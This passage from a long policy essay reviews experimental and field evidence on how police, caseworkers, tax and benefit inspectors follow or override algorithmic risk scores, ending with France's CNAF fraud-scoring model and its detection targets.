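Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, looked at professional judgment instead of ethnic stereotypes. They asked Dutch police officers where they would go to intercept a fleeing burglar, a gang that had robbed a cash machine, and the suspect in a stabbing. A mock AI system recommended one of two places. Earlier interviews with officers had established which place most of them would think sensible, such as the one near the motorway in the cash machine robbery. The recommendation agreed with that judgment in some cases and contradicted it in others, and it came with or without an explanation. The 124 officers judged 294 cases.

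In an experiment by Selten and colleagues, officers rated their trust in a recommendation about 0.4 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 7, when it went against professional judgment. Average trust in these contrary recommendations was still above the middle of the scale, at 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. The researchers conclude that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought, which is a stronger claim than these figures suggest.

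The link from trust to action was also weak. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that an officer followed the recommendation by about 28%. A difference of 0.4 points would therefore raise a 50% chance of following it to about 52%, if the difference worked only through trust. The experiment also had no right answer. An officer who followed the machine's recommendation to go to the motorway wasn't necessarily wrong, so the results can't show how often officers accept bad advice.

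The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who make selection decisions for a living. Participants saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and participants earned more if they chose well. Participants did not have to be public officials, but their task resembles an inspector's more closely than the school board task does.

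One group chose between applicants without help. A second had recommendations from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and a third from a "fair" model that left them out. Following either model every time would have earned most participants significantly more than their own choices did. But even when a model graded one applicant much higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The groups with a model earned no more than the group without one.

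Participants followed the generic model, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair one, and its advice changed whom they chose. They slightly favoured women without a model, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model, which itself strongly favoured men. The generic model also made them less likely to choose Italians. The fair model didn't remove bias by nationality.

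A score that people mostly ignore can still affect a group. A 55 to 45 split gives one side 22% more selections than the other, although a reviewer looking at any single choice would see a professional using her own judgment. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right, but participants followed their own preferences just as much with a model as without one, and the model had a small additional effect, so blind deference wasn't the cause.

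A more direct measure of automation bias is how often people accept wrong advice on tasks easy enough for them to know better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this measure to compare cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Both groups did identification tasks with an AI system that sometimes gave wrong advice. On easy tasks, cadets followed the wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, but the result suggests that experiments on the public may exaggerate how much professionals defer to AI.

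Some experiments use a looser measure. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, counts how often participants agree with the AI. High agreement, like a low number of overrides, isn't enough to show bias, because the AI's advice may be good.

### Attempts to reduce deference

Explaining the advice is the most popular remedy, but it has a poor record. In the police experiment, officers received reasons for the advice, such as that robbers often flee by motorway. These explanations raised trust by an average of 0.13 points, which is compatible with no effect. Selten and colleagues cite another experiment in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people in their experiment didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation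 of how the algorithm worked.

An explanation could have the same effect on an inspector. If the list gives irregular earnings as the reason for a household's high score, she has a plausible story before she opens the file. The explanation correctly describes how the model reached the score, but it adds no evidence of an error in this household's case beyond the score itself.

Warnings did no better. Gaudeul and colleagues told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate and that relying on the fair model would not, but participants followed both models equally.

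Showing people the machine's uncertainty seems more promising, since they should look harder when they know its confidence is low. The closest test, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), did not involve public decisions. It gave people "Top-2" assistance, which showed them the model's output directly, on 122 low-confidence questions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's own answer was correct. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, and they adopted the wrong answer more than half the time.

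The study treats this asymmetry as a sign of overreliance, but people with AI assistance did no worse than people without it on the questions the AI got wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the AI led them to abandon correct answers. They may have found those questions hard anyway. It does show that they couldn't tell which of the AI's answers to reject, on the questions where human judgment was most needed.

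A ranked list gives inspectors less information about uncertainty than a score does, because a case's place on the list doesn't show how likely an error is. An office could print the hit rate beside each group of cases, so that inspectors see, for example, that three quarters of the households in a group turn out to have been paid correctly. None of the experiments described here tested this.

The evidence is better for making people judge a case before they see the advice. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that this reduces overreliance, but that people like and trust such designs less than ones that show the advice at once. The dislike matters because staff who resent a procedure find ways round it. The method also takes time, since inspectors have to reach their own view of each case.

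Withholding the risk score until the inspector has formed her own view can help her judge a file, but not choose whom to check. She can examine a file and draw a conclusion before she learns its score, much as she would if flagged and random cases looked the same. But she can't form her own view of 10,000 households before she sees which ones are at the top of the list. The list is there to advise her on whom to check, so hiding it would defeat its purpose.

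None of these experiments required people to write down their reasons. The closest evidence is a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in which people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. This suggests that written reasons might help if someone reads them and cares whether they are right. Inspectors would also have to give reasons both for checking a flagged household and for skipping one. If only skipping required a reason, following the list would be easier, whatever the inspector thought of it.

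### From three teachers to a list of households

The experiments with Dutch officials suggest that people who have good evidence in front of them don't abandon it for a score. Inspectors seldom have such evidence in front of them. The school board saw three written assessments beside three scores in one small table, so the contradiction was obvious. An inspector may have to open a file and read several letters to discover that the score is wrong. When she is choosing from a list, she may have no evidence except the score, and following it is then reasonable. The experiment therefore probably understates how often inspectors follow a wrong score.

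Another reason the teacher experiment may well underestimate the score's influence on who gets checked is that dismissing a teacher is a more serious decision than opening a check. Dismissal ends her employment at the school, whereas opening a check only starts an examination, and an inspector can tell herself that an honest household will lose only time. People probably need less persuasion to open a check, so the experiment is better evidence about how inspectors conclude checks than about how they decide to open them.

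Participants in these experiments also had no backlog. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that competing tasks weaken monitoring, a busy inspector will search less for evidence against the score than a volunteer with one decision to make. She might also postpone difficult cases, departing from the list for reasons unrelated to its quality. The experiments may therefore understate how often inspectors accept a wrong score and overstate how closely they follow the list's order.

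Having participants judge one case at a time also removes most errors of omission. Every participant saw every teacher, pair of applicants or crime that the researchers had prepared, but inspectors don't open the files of households far down the list. Experiments of this kind can't capture the list's largest effect, which is on those unopened files, so they understate how far a score decides who is checked.

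Because the experiments set no target, they may also understate how closely an inspector follows the list when she needs it to reach a target for errors found, even if they measure her automation bias correctly. A target for money recovered can draw her away from the top of the list, so in that case the experiments could overstate how closely she follows it.

Participants in the school board experiment did not get into trouble for ignoring a score that later proved right. An inspector who skips a flagged household may have to explain herself if it turns out to have committed fraud, and she is less likely to hear about a needless check. That imbalance should make real inspectors follow flags more than participants did. A penalty for wrong accusations would make them follow flags less, and so might holding them accountable for accuracy, as in Skitka's second experiment.

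Experience with a score could make inspectors defer to it more or less. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect officials to defer more as they get used to systems that perform well, but inspectors may not have that experience with fraud scores. An inspector who finds nothing in three flagged cases out of four is constantly reminded that the score is often wrong, whereas the school board was only told by the researchers that theirs was 95% accurate. But if she finds even less when she chooses cases herself, she may come to trust the score more. An experiment with a single session can't show which effect is stronger.

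Selective adherence is particularly hard to measure in a survey, because people who know that researchers are watching may suppress a prejudice they would act on at work. Both Dutch experiments on it therefore probably understate the problem, and the one with civil servants probably also reflects unusual caution after the scandal.

Many laboratory experiments also make automation bias look worse than it is in real practice, because they pay members of the public small sums for tasks they have no stake in and ask them to judge things they know nothing about. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Among the nine that did, the evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs.

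That is some reassurance about inspectors, who know their field and have to live with their decisions. It also fits *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a field experiment in child protection in which workers with real caseloads didn't mechanically follow the predictions. But knowing the job protects an inspector only against advice she has the time and evidence to question, and the experts in these studies usually had both.

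## Field studies of staff who could depart from the score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect decide which calls to investigate, and since August 2016 they have had a risk score to help them. This arrangement is closer to a fraud list than any of the laboratory tasks were. Investigation is the default above a cut-off score, and call workers need a supervisor's approval to override it. They also have real caseloads, and the county can't investigate every call.

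### A hotline that displayed wrong scores

The county's tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, uses records of past child welfare cases, benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. One model estimates how likely the authorities are to place a child outside the home, and another estimates how likely somebody is to call about the same child again. The tool turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the call worker sees the highest score of any child in the case. If a child scores 18 or more for placement outside the home, the screen also shows a "mandatory" flag. Despite the flag's name, a call worker can still close the case if a supervisor agrees.

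Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the facts the models needed, so a family with a long record could look like a family with none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that call workers had seen with the scores they should have seen. The error provided evidence that researchers could not ethically have obtained by experiment, because they would have had to show false scores to people making decisions about real children.

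Call workers opened an investigation in 66% of the cases flagged on screen, and in 57% of those flagged only because of the fault. They investigated about 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of the cases whose correct scores were that low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

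The investigations suggest that call workers were usually right to distrust these low scores and so avoided many errors of omission. In the same middle range, more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low later received county services, compared with 15% of the others.

There is much less evidence on errors of commission. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later reanalysed the episode in a paper with the same main title and found only 41 cases with a wrong flag. If the earlier 57% comes from a similar number of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 72%, and the gap between 57% and 66% could easily be due to chance.

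In their reanalysis, which controlled for the month, the kind of allegation and the individual call worker, a wrong flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4. Investigations opened after a wrong flag were also less likely to lead to services or to the reopening of an old case, as one would expect if the flag had led staff to open cases they should have left alone. Neither result was significant at the 1% level the researchers had chosen, and they describe the results as a slight tendency towards automation bias.

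A family's characteristics also affected whether the fault changed its score, so families whose scores were too low may have been riskier than even their correct scores suggested. Staff might have investigated more of them anyway.

Call workers could also notice this kind of mistake, because the correct records were still in the county's data system. Someone who doubted a low score could look up the earlier cases that the model had missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff had this access and had learned the job before the tool existed, but they couldn't test either explanation. An inspector who faces an ordinary false positive has no such records to consult, because the model has used the right data. The household resembles others that were overpaid, and only a check will reveal that nothing is wrong.

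### What the flag changed

The tool changed which families the county investigated. Fogliato and colleagues worked out which earlier cases the tool would have flagged if it had existed then. Their cases differ from those in the first paper, and their rates are higher throughout, so the two papers' percentages aren't comparable.

| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases at or above the cut-off | 65% investigated | 77% investigated |
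| Cases below the cut-off | 61% investigated | 49% investigated |
| All cases | 63% investigated | 57% investigated |

Before the launch, families above the future cut-off were four percentage points more likely to be investigated than families below it, and afterwards they were 28 points more likely. Because the county had limited staff, investigating more of the higher-scoring families meant investigating fewer of the lower-scoring ones. The share of investigations that led to services or to the reopening of an old case also rose from 25% to 33%, so the new selection seems to have been better by the county's own standards.

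In the regression, nearly all of this shift is associated with the cut-off. Being above it multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 3.2 more than it had before the launch, while each extra point of score made about as much difference as it had when nobody could see the score. The fault casts doubt on whether the approval rule caused the shift. If it had, call workers should have opened fewer of the cases that lost their flag because of the fault, but they opened about as many. Most of those cases still had fairly high scores on the screen, and some may have been unusually risky. The study therefore can't separate the effect of needing a supervisor's approval from that of seeing a high number.

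The override rate in Allegheny was about a third, even though staff had to convince a supervisor, so the score wasn't decisive. It still strongly influenced decisions, and that mattered to a family just below the cut-off.

Overrides also kept the racial gap in investigations smaller than the score alone would have made it. Before the launch, the county investigated 68% of cases that involved a black child and 59% of other cases. Afterwards it investigated 62% and 53%, so the gap stayed at nine points. If it had taken the highest displayed scores until it reached the same total, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points. Unlike judges in Kentucky, the call workers did not follow the score more readily for one group than for the other. This is evidence against selective adherence in this office, but there were too few wrong scores in each group for Fogliato and colleagues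 to tell whether staff corrected mistakes equally well for both.

### Caseworkers who saw the score last

Allegheny's records contain decisions but not the reasons for them. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied caseworkers' reasons in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams meet to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The county filmed the meetings, and the researchers transcribed 41 of them, covering 207 reports. The county had also randomly chosen which teams could see a risk score. Those teams discussed the family's history and the new report and came to a view before looking up the score, which again ran from 1 to 20. They could ignore it without asking anyone.

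Scores in the middle didn't help the caseworkers. One team couldn't decide about a complicated case, looked up the score, found an 8 and was still unsure. A caseworker who saw a 12 called it "a very neutral number for me". Caseworkers paid more attention to very high and very low scores, but when a score matched their own view, they usually just moved on to the next case. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question such a score.

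When a team disagreed with a score, it looked for what was wrong with the score. Caseworkers argued that the model relied too heavily on a family's past, gave too much weight to facts such as a parent's drinking, or didn't account for the circumstances. One team closed a case with a score of 19 because it thought the score reflected old problems that the county had already investigated. Some of these arguments were good, since the model didn't use the current report. Others rested on mistakes about how the model worked, and caseworkers often wrongly assumed that it used parents' criminal records.

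Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, the team had meant to close a case of suspected physical abuse but reconsidered some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already looking into the same child. Both changes led to a closer look at a family. Eiermann and colleagues link this to a larger randomised trial of the same tool, in which caseworkers who saw scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

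Across all the reports, the researchers found no significant association between score and decision. But their estimate is imprecise, and is compatible with a ten-point rise in the score multiplying the odds of an investigation by anything from about 0.4 to 1.8. The caseworkers also knew researchers were filming them, and the tool was new.

Beside each score, the county's screen also showed the share of children with that score whom the authorities later placed outside the home, which was 35% for a score of 20 and under 5% for scores below 9. The caseworkers talked only about the score. If a fraud office prints hit rates beside the cases on its list to make inspectors more cautious, the inspectors may not read the rates.

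An office that flags 200 of its 10,000 claimants for fraud checks is taking the top 2%, all of whom would score 20 on Douglas County's scale. Caseworkers there took scores that high seriously, but many of the scores they saw were middling. The small effect in Douglas County therefore probably understates how much attention inspectors give a fraud list.

Inspectors who first hear of a household from the list would also have no earlier opinion to compare with the score. The Douglas County caseworkers had discussed each family for several minutes before they saw a score, and most of their overrides came from comparing it with what they already thought. But if every case on the list looks extreme, inspectors may not care whether a household is 5th or 150th, and may choose by distance or by how quick the check looks. There is no direct evidence for these predictions about inspectors, since nobody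 in Douglas County had a list to work through.

### Tax inspectors in Senegal

Tax inspectors in Senegal choose whom to audit from thousands of firms, and they haven't recently opened the files of most of them. Until 2018 they picked every audit themselves, using rules of thumb such as avoiding small or recently audited firms. The tax administration then let researchers use a risk-scoring algorithm to choose about half of the firms in the annual audit programme. According to *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits than their own. The algorithm's audits also detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

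The team's interim paper, *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), explains how the scoring worked. A firm got a high score if its tax declarations did not match what customs, public purchasers or trading partners had reported, or if its figures were unusual compared with those of similar firms. The researchers used an explicit formula that inspectors could follow, partly because there were too few past audit results to train a more complicated model.

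Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) registered *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, a trial to test whether selection by staff or by risk score was better at detecting firms that broke the rules and at raising the yield of audits. For full audits, which a team of inspectors carries out at the firm's premises, the tax unit chose half of the cases and the other half were selected by score. For desk audits, which one inspector does from the office, each inspector chose 45% of the cases, another 45% were selected by score, and the last 10% were picked at random.

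The official programme included both cases selected by the algorithm and cases selected by inspectors, and superiors pressed inspectors to put equal effort into them. But an inspector could still override the algorithm, without arguing with anyone, by never starting an audit it had selected. Bachas and colleagues found in 2022 that inspectors were more reluctant to start the algorithm's full audits than its desk audits. Full audits can last up to a year, so inspectors would most want to choose those themselves.

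Inspectors may have completed fewer of the algorithm's audits because it chose less promising firms. In the interim data, the firms inspectors chose had revenues 50% to 80% larger on average, and a larger firm that hides the same share of its income owes more. However, Brockmeyer reports in a 2024 seminar abstract that the recorded differences between the firms don't account for the lower completion rate. Brockmeyer also reports that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff, so a heavier workload doesn't explain the rate either. The remaining explanations are that inspectors had information missing from the data, or that they simply preferred their own choices.

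The evasion figures can't show whether the algorithm chose poor cases or the inspectors searched its firms less thoroughly, because the same inspectors carried out both kinds of audit. A less thorough search would have found less evasion even in well-chosen cases. In the interim results, the algorithm's cases were more likely than the inspectors' own to reveal evasion among firms with outside data, such as customs records, but less likely among firms without it. Outside data existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. This suggests that the algorithm chose badly where it had little data. Customs records may also make evasion easy to prove, even for an inspector who makes little effort.

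The size of the effect varies considerably between versions of the study. In the 2022 version, the gap in starting audits was four points, and the two methods uncovered statistically equivalent amounts. Another version of the abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* gives 18 points and 89% less evasion. The *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 17 points and 47%, and World Bank analysts confirmed that its data and code produce the published results. In every version, inspectors did fewer of the algorithm's audits, but how much evasion the algorithm missed is far less certain.

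The International Growth Centre (IGC), a research organisation, cites the Senegal trial as evidence that implementation is the main bottleneck for such algorithms. This interpretation assumes the skipped audits were worth doing. If inspectors skipped them because they expected to find little, and were right, requiring every audit would have taken time from better cases. Bachas and colleagues lean towards this view. They consider the results consistent with real expertise among inspectors, and estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. But such a model would have had to learn from past audits, mostly of firms that inspectors had chosen.

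In another study in Senegal, *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) found that algorithms valued property for tax in Dakar better than officials did. They attributed the difference to the officials' limited knowledge and found no sign that collusion explained it. Choosing which firms to audit is a different task from valuing property, so the same may not hold for an inspectorate.

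Even an accurate score may give an inspector little to act on. The IGC describes a model that could accurately identify ghost firms from tax returns in an Indian state but didn't necessarily lead to more enforcement. The model had learned from proxies that didn't always correspond to punishable offences. An inspector who keeps finding such cases has a sensible reason to stop following the score.

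### Restaurants with a better ranking

In Senegal the inspectors may have been right to prefer their own choices, but restaurant inspectors in another study apparently were not. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, by Hyunjin Kim, Edward Glaeser and colleagues (2024), evaluates a pilot in a city department that inspects restaurants. The researchers compared two algorithms, one simple and one more sophisticated, that ranked restaurants so that inspectors could go to the worst first. Both predicted violations substantially better than the department's usual way of choosing.

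The better predictions didn't lead to better decisions. Inspectors used their authority to override the rankings, partly to serve the department's other aims, and their overrides didn't improve the results. The researchers also contacted 55 inspection departments. Some had tried using data to set priorities, but all of them left inspectors considerable freedom to choose.

Together with the Senegal trial, this shows that the override rate is a poor guide to the quality of a score, because inspectors departed from one algorithm that seems to have been less accurate than they were and from two that were more accurate.

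The restaurant result is also some evidence against the claim that a ranked list by itself decides who gets checked. These inspectors had a ranking that was better than their own judgment and still didn't follow it. But a restaurant inspector is often choosing when to visit, not whether to, since the department will want to see every restaurant eventually. A benefit claimant far down a list may never be checked, so an inspector who adds a household from outside the list changes more than one who reorders restaurants.

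### A cut-off for dangerous workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a much simpler score to choose which workplaces to inspect. Under its Site-Specific Targeting programme, employers in hazardous industries reported their injuries, and workplaces with injury rates above a cut-off went on an inspection list. The rate measured past injuries, so inspectors had no model to distrust.

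Ling Li and Perry Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above the cut-off with those just below it. Inspections rose sharply at the cut-off, which is good evidence that being on the list caused the increase. But OSHA didn't inspect every workplace on the list, and workplaces below the cut-off could still be inspected for other reasons, such as an accident or a complaint.

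Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off is the strongest design in these studies for showing that the cut-off changes who gets checked, but it can't be used everywhere. Fogliato and colleagues considered it for Allegheny and decided against it, because the inputs to that score change in steps and families on either side of the line may differ in important ways. At OSHA, an employer who knew the cut-off in advance could have stayed below it by not reporting an injury or two.

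Li and Singleton used the jump to measure the effect of inspections. They found fewer injuries serious enough to keep people off work or restrict their duties in the following calendar year, and no effect after that. Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel found a longer-lasting effect in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023). OSHA had allocated some inspections at random, which allowed them to estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, or 9%. They also estimated that OSHA could have prevented about twice as many if it had chosen workplaces by the number of injuries a model predicted. So inspectors can follow a cut-off and still miss many workplaces where they would prevent more injuries.

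### Why staff followed some scores more than others

These agencies differed in what happened to a high-scoring case if nobody objected, and in how much trouble it was to object.

| Setting | What happens by default | What a departure takes | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny, flagged calls | An investigation | A supervisor's approval | Investigated 66% |
| Douglas County | The team's first view stands | Nothing | Changed two decisions because of a high score |
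| Senegal | The audit is on the annual programme | Leaving it undone | Were 17 points less likely to do it than an audit of their own choice |
| Restaurants | The inspector chooses | Nothing | Chose no better than before |
| US workplaces | The workplace is on the inspection list | Departing from the agency's plan | Inspected many more just above the cut-off |

Staff followed the score most where a high score triggered a check unless someone stopped it. That fits the idea that defaults matter, but none of these studies tested it by giving some staff a default and others none. Allegheny and Douglas County also differ in other ways. In Douglas County, teams made each decision together. They saw the score only after they had formed a view, which laboratory research suggests would make them defer to it less.

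It is hard to separate the effect of a default from the effect of the effort needed to override it. In Allegheny, a call worker had to persuade a supervisor, and one team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision to close a case "because of the score". An inspector in Senegal could do her own cases first. This difference probably explains some of the gap, but the researchers compared algorithms with people and didn't vary how hard it was to override them.

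In the Senegal trial, a random selection of desk audits came with a summary of the main risks and detailed data about the firm from outside sources. Bachas and colleagues report in their interim results that inspectors were more likely to start these audits but did not find significantly more evasion. Benefit offices could expect something similar if they attach the reasons for a score to each file. Inspectors would open more of the listed cases, but the extra checks might be no better than the ones they would otherwise have made.

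The evidence for local knowledge is indirect. Allegheny's call workers had the records and the phone call, Douglas County's teams had the new report, and Senegal's inspectors seem to have known things about firms that no database contained. Staff in all three places overrode the score, but the restaurant inspectors also did so and gained nothing by it. Having their own information seems to make people more willing to depart from a score, whether or not the information is good. Researchers could test this by giving some inspectors the full file and others only the score, but none of these studies did.

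The effect of travel also has to be inferred. Call workers don't travel when they open a case, because someone else makes the visit. Inspectors who make their own visits spend hours on the road if they follow the list's order, which is why CNAF's inspectors in France plan their routes. Senegal's inspectors were more reluctant to do audits at a firm's premises than desk audits. But on-site audits also take longer and involve a whole team, so distance may have had little to do with their reluctance.

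None of these studies tested targets. The Senegal trial left inspectors' pay and careers as they were, and the law there wouldn't have allowed the researchers to change the financial incentives. Inspectors could therefore prefer their own cases with little risk to their pay or careers. An inspector who has to find 50 errors, and finds more with the list than without it, has more to lose by ignoring it, so the overrides in these studies may be a poor guide to how many she would make.

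## Records from France's family benefit checks

None of the field studies tested what inspectors do when they have both a ranked list and a target. France's family benefits fund, CNAF, has used both, and it has counted how often households with different scores are checked. Its figures come from its own reports, the minutes of its ethics committee, and briefs by Alexis Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, the lawyer for the organisations that have asked the Conseil d'État to end the scoring. He cites CNAF's defence by page, but he picks the passages that help his clients.

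### One score and 101 lists

CNAF's 101 local offices carry out the checks based on its monthly scores. Each office produces its own ranked "datamining lists" for its inspectors, according to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en réplique*, a brief of December 2025.

No single national score triggers a check. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh says the effective cut-off varies from office to office, as it would if each office worked down its list from the highest score until it ran out of staff time. Suppose two offices each pay 100,000 households, with the same spread of scores. One has enough staff for 2,000 score-based checks and reaches a score of 0.82, while the other has enough for only 1,000 and stops at 0.91. The first office would then check a household with a score of 0.87, but the second would not.

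The national total also varies. A second brief by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, *Mémoire en observations*, from January 2026, cites 254,158 score-based checks in 2021, enough to check 1.9% of households. The 166,000 checks in 2024 were enough for 1.2%. If every office had strictly followed the order of its list, a household 1.5% of the way down would have been checked in 2021 but not in 2024.

How far down the ranking of scores inspectors go also affects which groups they check. Single parents head 16% of the households, and 31% of those households have a long overpayment, against 18% of all households. In November 2025 a working group of CNAF's ethics committee estimated that single parents would make up about half of the households checked if inspectors took the top 1% of scores, and 40% to 43% if they took the top 5%. Checking more households would therefore make the selection less disproportionate,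 but it would also raise the number of single parents checked from roughly 69,000 to at least 276,000.

### The model since January 2026

CNAF built its previous model in 2018 from data that ended in March 2017, and used it until the end of 2025. The new model still predicts long overpayments. It ignores underpayments, although they make up a quarter of the value of the errors that checks correct. According to the minutes of an October meeting, CNAF's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), this is because claimants or offices correct 90% of underpayments over time without such a check, but only 40% of overpayments.

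The model has two parts because France changed how people declare their income. Since March 2025, claimants of the in-work benefit and of the minimum income benefit, the RSA, have received forms already filled in with figures from employers and other bodies. Inspectors look back over two years, so for now most files cover months both before and after the change. The first part has 17 variables and scores the earlier months, and the second has 11 and scores the later ones. CNAF weights the two results by the number of months each covers.

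In September 2026, for example, 18 of the last 24 months came after the change, so the second part made up three quarters of the score. A household with 0.8 on the first part and 0.4 on the second had a score of 0.5. Six months earlier, the same results would have given it 0.6. The first part disappears in March 2027.

The table gives some of the multipliers that CNAF publishes. Each one compares the household with a reference group for that variable.

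| Household | Months before the change | Months after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Has a child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Has a partner without a job | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Receives over €1,400 a month in benefits | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Went on or off the RSA at least twice in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Lowered its pre-filled income at least twice | not used | 2.9 |
| Earns at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |
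| Has a guardian who manages the file | 0.3 | 0.3 |

CNAF left out sex and address because no benefit rule could explain why they would affect the risk. It considered nationality too sensitive to include, even though some rules differ for foreigners. Disability benefits passed this first review but were left out later because they didn't improve the predictions. CNAF also excluded earlier checks and disputes, so a past check doesn't raise a household's score.

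CNAF also removed data on behaviour, such as how often a claimant logs in or phones. Versions from 2010 and 2014 had counted days with a web connection and emails sent. The one exception is the variable for changes to pre-filled income. It covers people who lowered the figure by more than €150 a month on average, in at least two declarations, when no specialist unit had verified the correction. For a household with an 18% risk, this raises the estimate to about 39%. CNAF told the committee that such corrections are rare and usually wrong, and 48% of the sampled households in this group did have a long overpayment. But it also acknowledged that the pre-filled data sometimes contain errors, mostly because information arrives late. The model cannot distinguish a claimant who twice rightly corrects the figure because of a late payslip from one who is hiding income.

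Single parenthood isn't a variable either. Nearly all single parents fall into the reference group for the employment variable, so that variable doesn't change their scores. Their scores are high because of the benefits they receive and how their income varies.

In tests between April and July 2025, files picked by the first part of the new model contained a long overpayment more often than files picked by the old model, and the average overpayment was larger. The minutes include no figures. All the available records of who was checked concern the old model.

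### Targets for checks and for fraud

An internal CNAF note describes how managers began tracking the work of on-site inspectors, who numbered 692 in 2018. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group and the first claimant in the lawsuit, obtained the note through a request for documents. According to Vincent (2019), in *Présentation des principales évolutions du métier de contrôleur des situations individuelles*, CNAF introduced a target for on-site checks in 2014, "individualised" based on the risk scores. In 2017 it added a dashboard that showed results by inspector and a grid to help managers evaluate them.

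It is unclear from the note whether CNAF set a separate 2014 target for each inspector or for each office. An office with many high-scoring households may have had to do more visits. In either case, CNAF used the scores both to set the number of checks and to suggest which households to check. If an inspector's workload depends on the number of high scorers in her area, the obvious way to fill it is to check those households.

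In June 2025, CNAF's director general, Nicolas Grivel, told the ethics committee that the offices have precise targets which are "global and not individualised", according to CNAF's minutes. This may mean that CNAF dropped individual targets after 2014, or that it never had any below office level. An office's target still affects inspectors if a manager divides it among them, and a manager with a dashboard can see who is behind. In 2025 about 700 inspectors made 83,196 on-site checks, or roughly 119 each.

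The State also sets CNAF a target, in euros, for the amount of fraud it detects. According to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the target for 2019 was €310 million. The offices found €323.7 million that year, up from €304.6 million in 2018. The current agreement between the State and CNAF runs from 2023 to 2027. According to a more recent report from the Assemblée nationale, the local offices have limited autonomy and must contribute to the targets agreed with the State.

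CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) reports the latest results without a target to compare them with, so it doesn't show whether the offices were under pressure to find more fraud.

| Year | Frauds found | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48,692 | €351.4 million | €7,217 |
| 2023 | 46,866 | about €374 million | €7,981 |
| 2024 | 49,030 | €449.2 million | €9,163 |
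| 2025 | 48,863 | €508.8 million | €10,412 |

(The total for 2023 is the number of frauds times the average, because CNAF's table repeats an unrelated figure there.)

The total value of detected fraud rose by 45% in three years while the number of cases hardly changed, so the average case was larger. CNAF credits better targeting. HCFiPS (2026), an official advisory council on the funding of social protection, warns against reading the 20% rise from 2023 to 2024 as an increase in fraud itself.

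The risk score is of limited help in meeting a target set in euros, because it treats an overpayment of €700 the same as one of €20,000. A national service set up in 2021 looks for the expensive cases, such as stolen identities and claimants who live abroad. Its selections led to 30% of the frauds found in 2024, compared with 26% for the score. So the euro target probably leads inspectors to spend less time on cases at the top of the datamining list, as the theory of targets predicts. But it's impossible to tell how much less from the totals, because CNAF doesn't report how inspectors divided their time.

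Pressure to meet the target may grow. Thomas Desmoulins, CNAF's deputy director for checks, expects results to fall in 2026 and 2027 because pre-filled forms prevent many of the errors inspectors used to find. He calls this a good thing, but if the target doesn't change, each remaining check will have to bring in more.

### Under 1% of checks, or about half

CNAF often points out that the score is behind fewer than 1% of its checks. The share depends heavily on which checks one counts.

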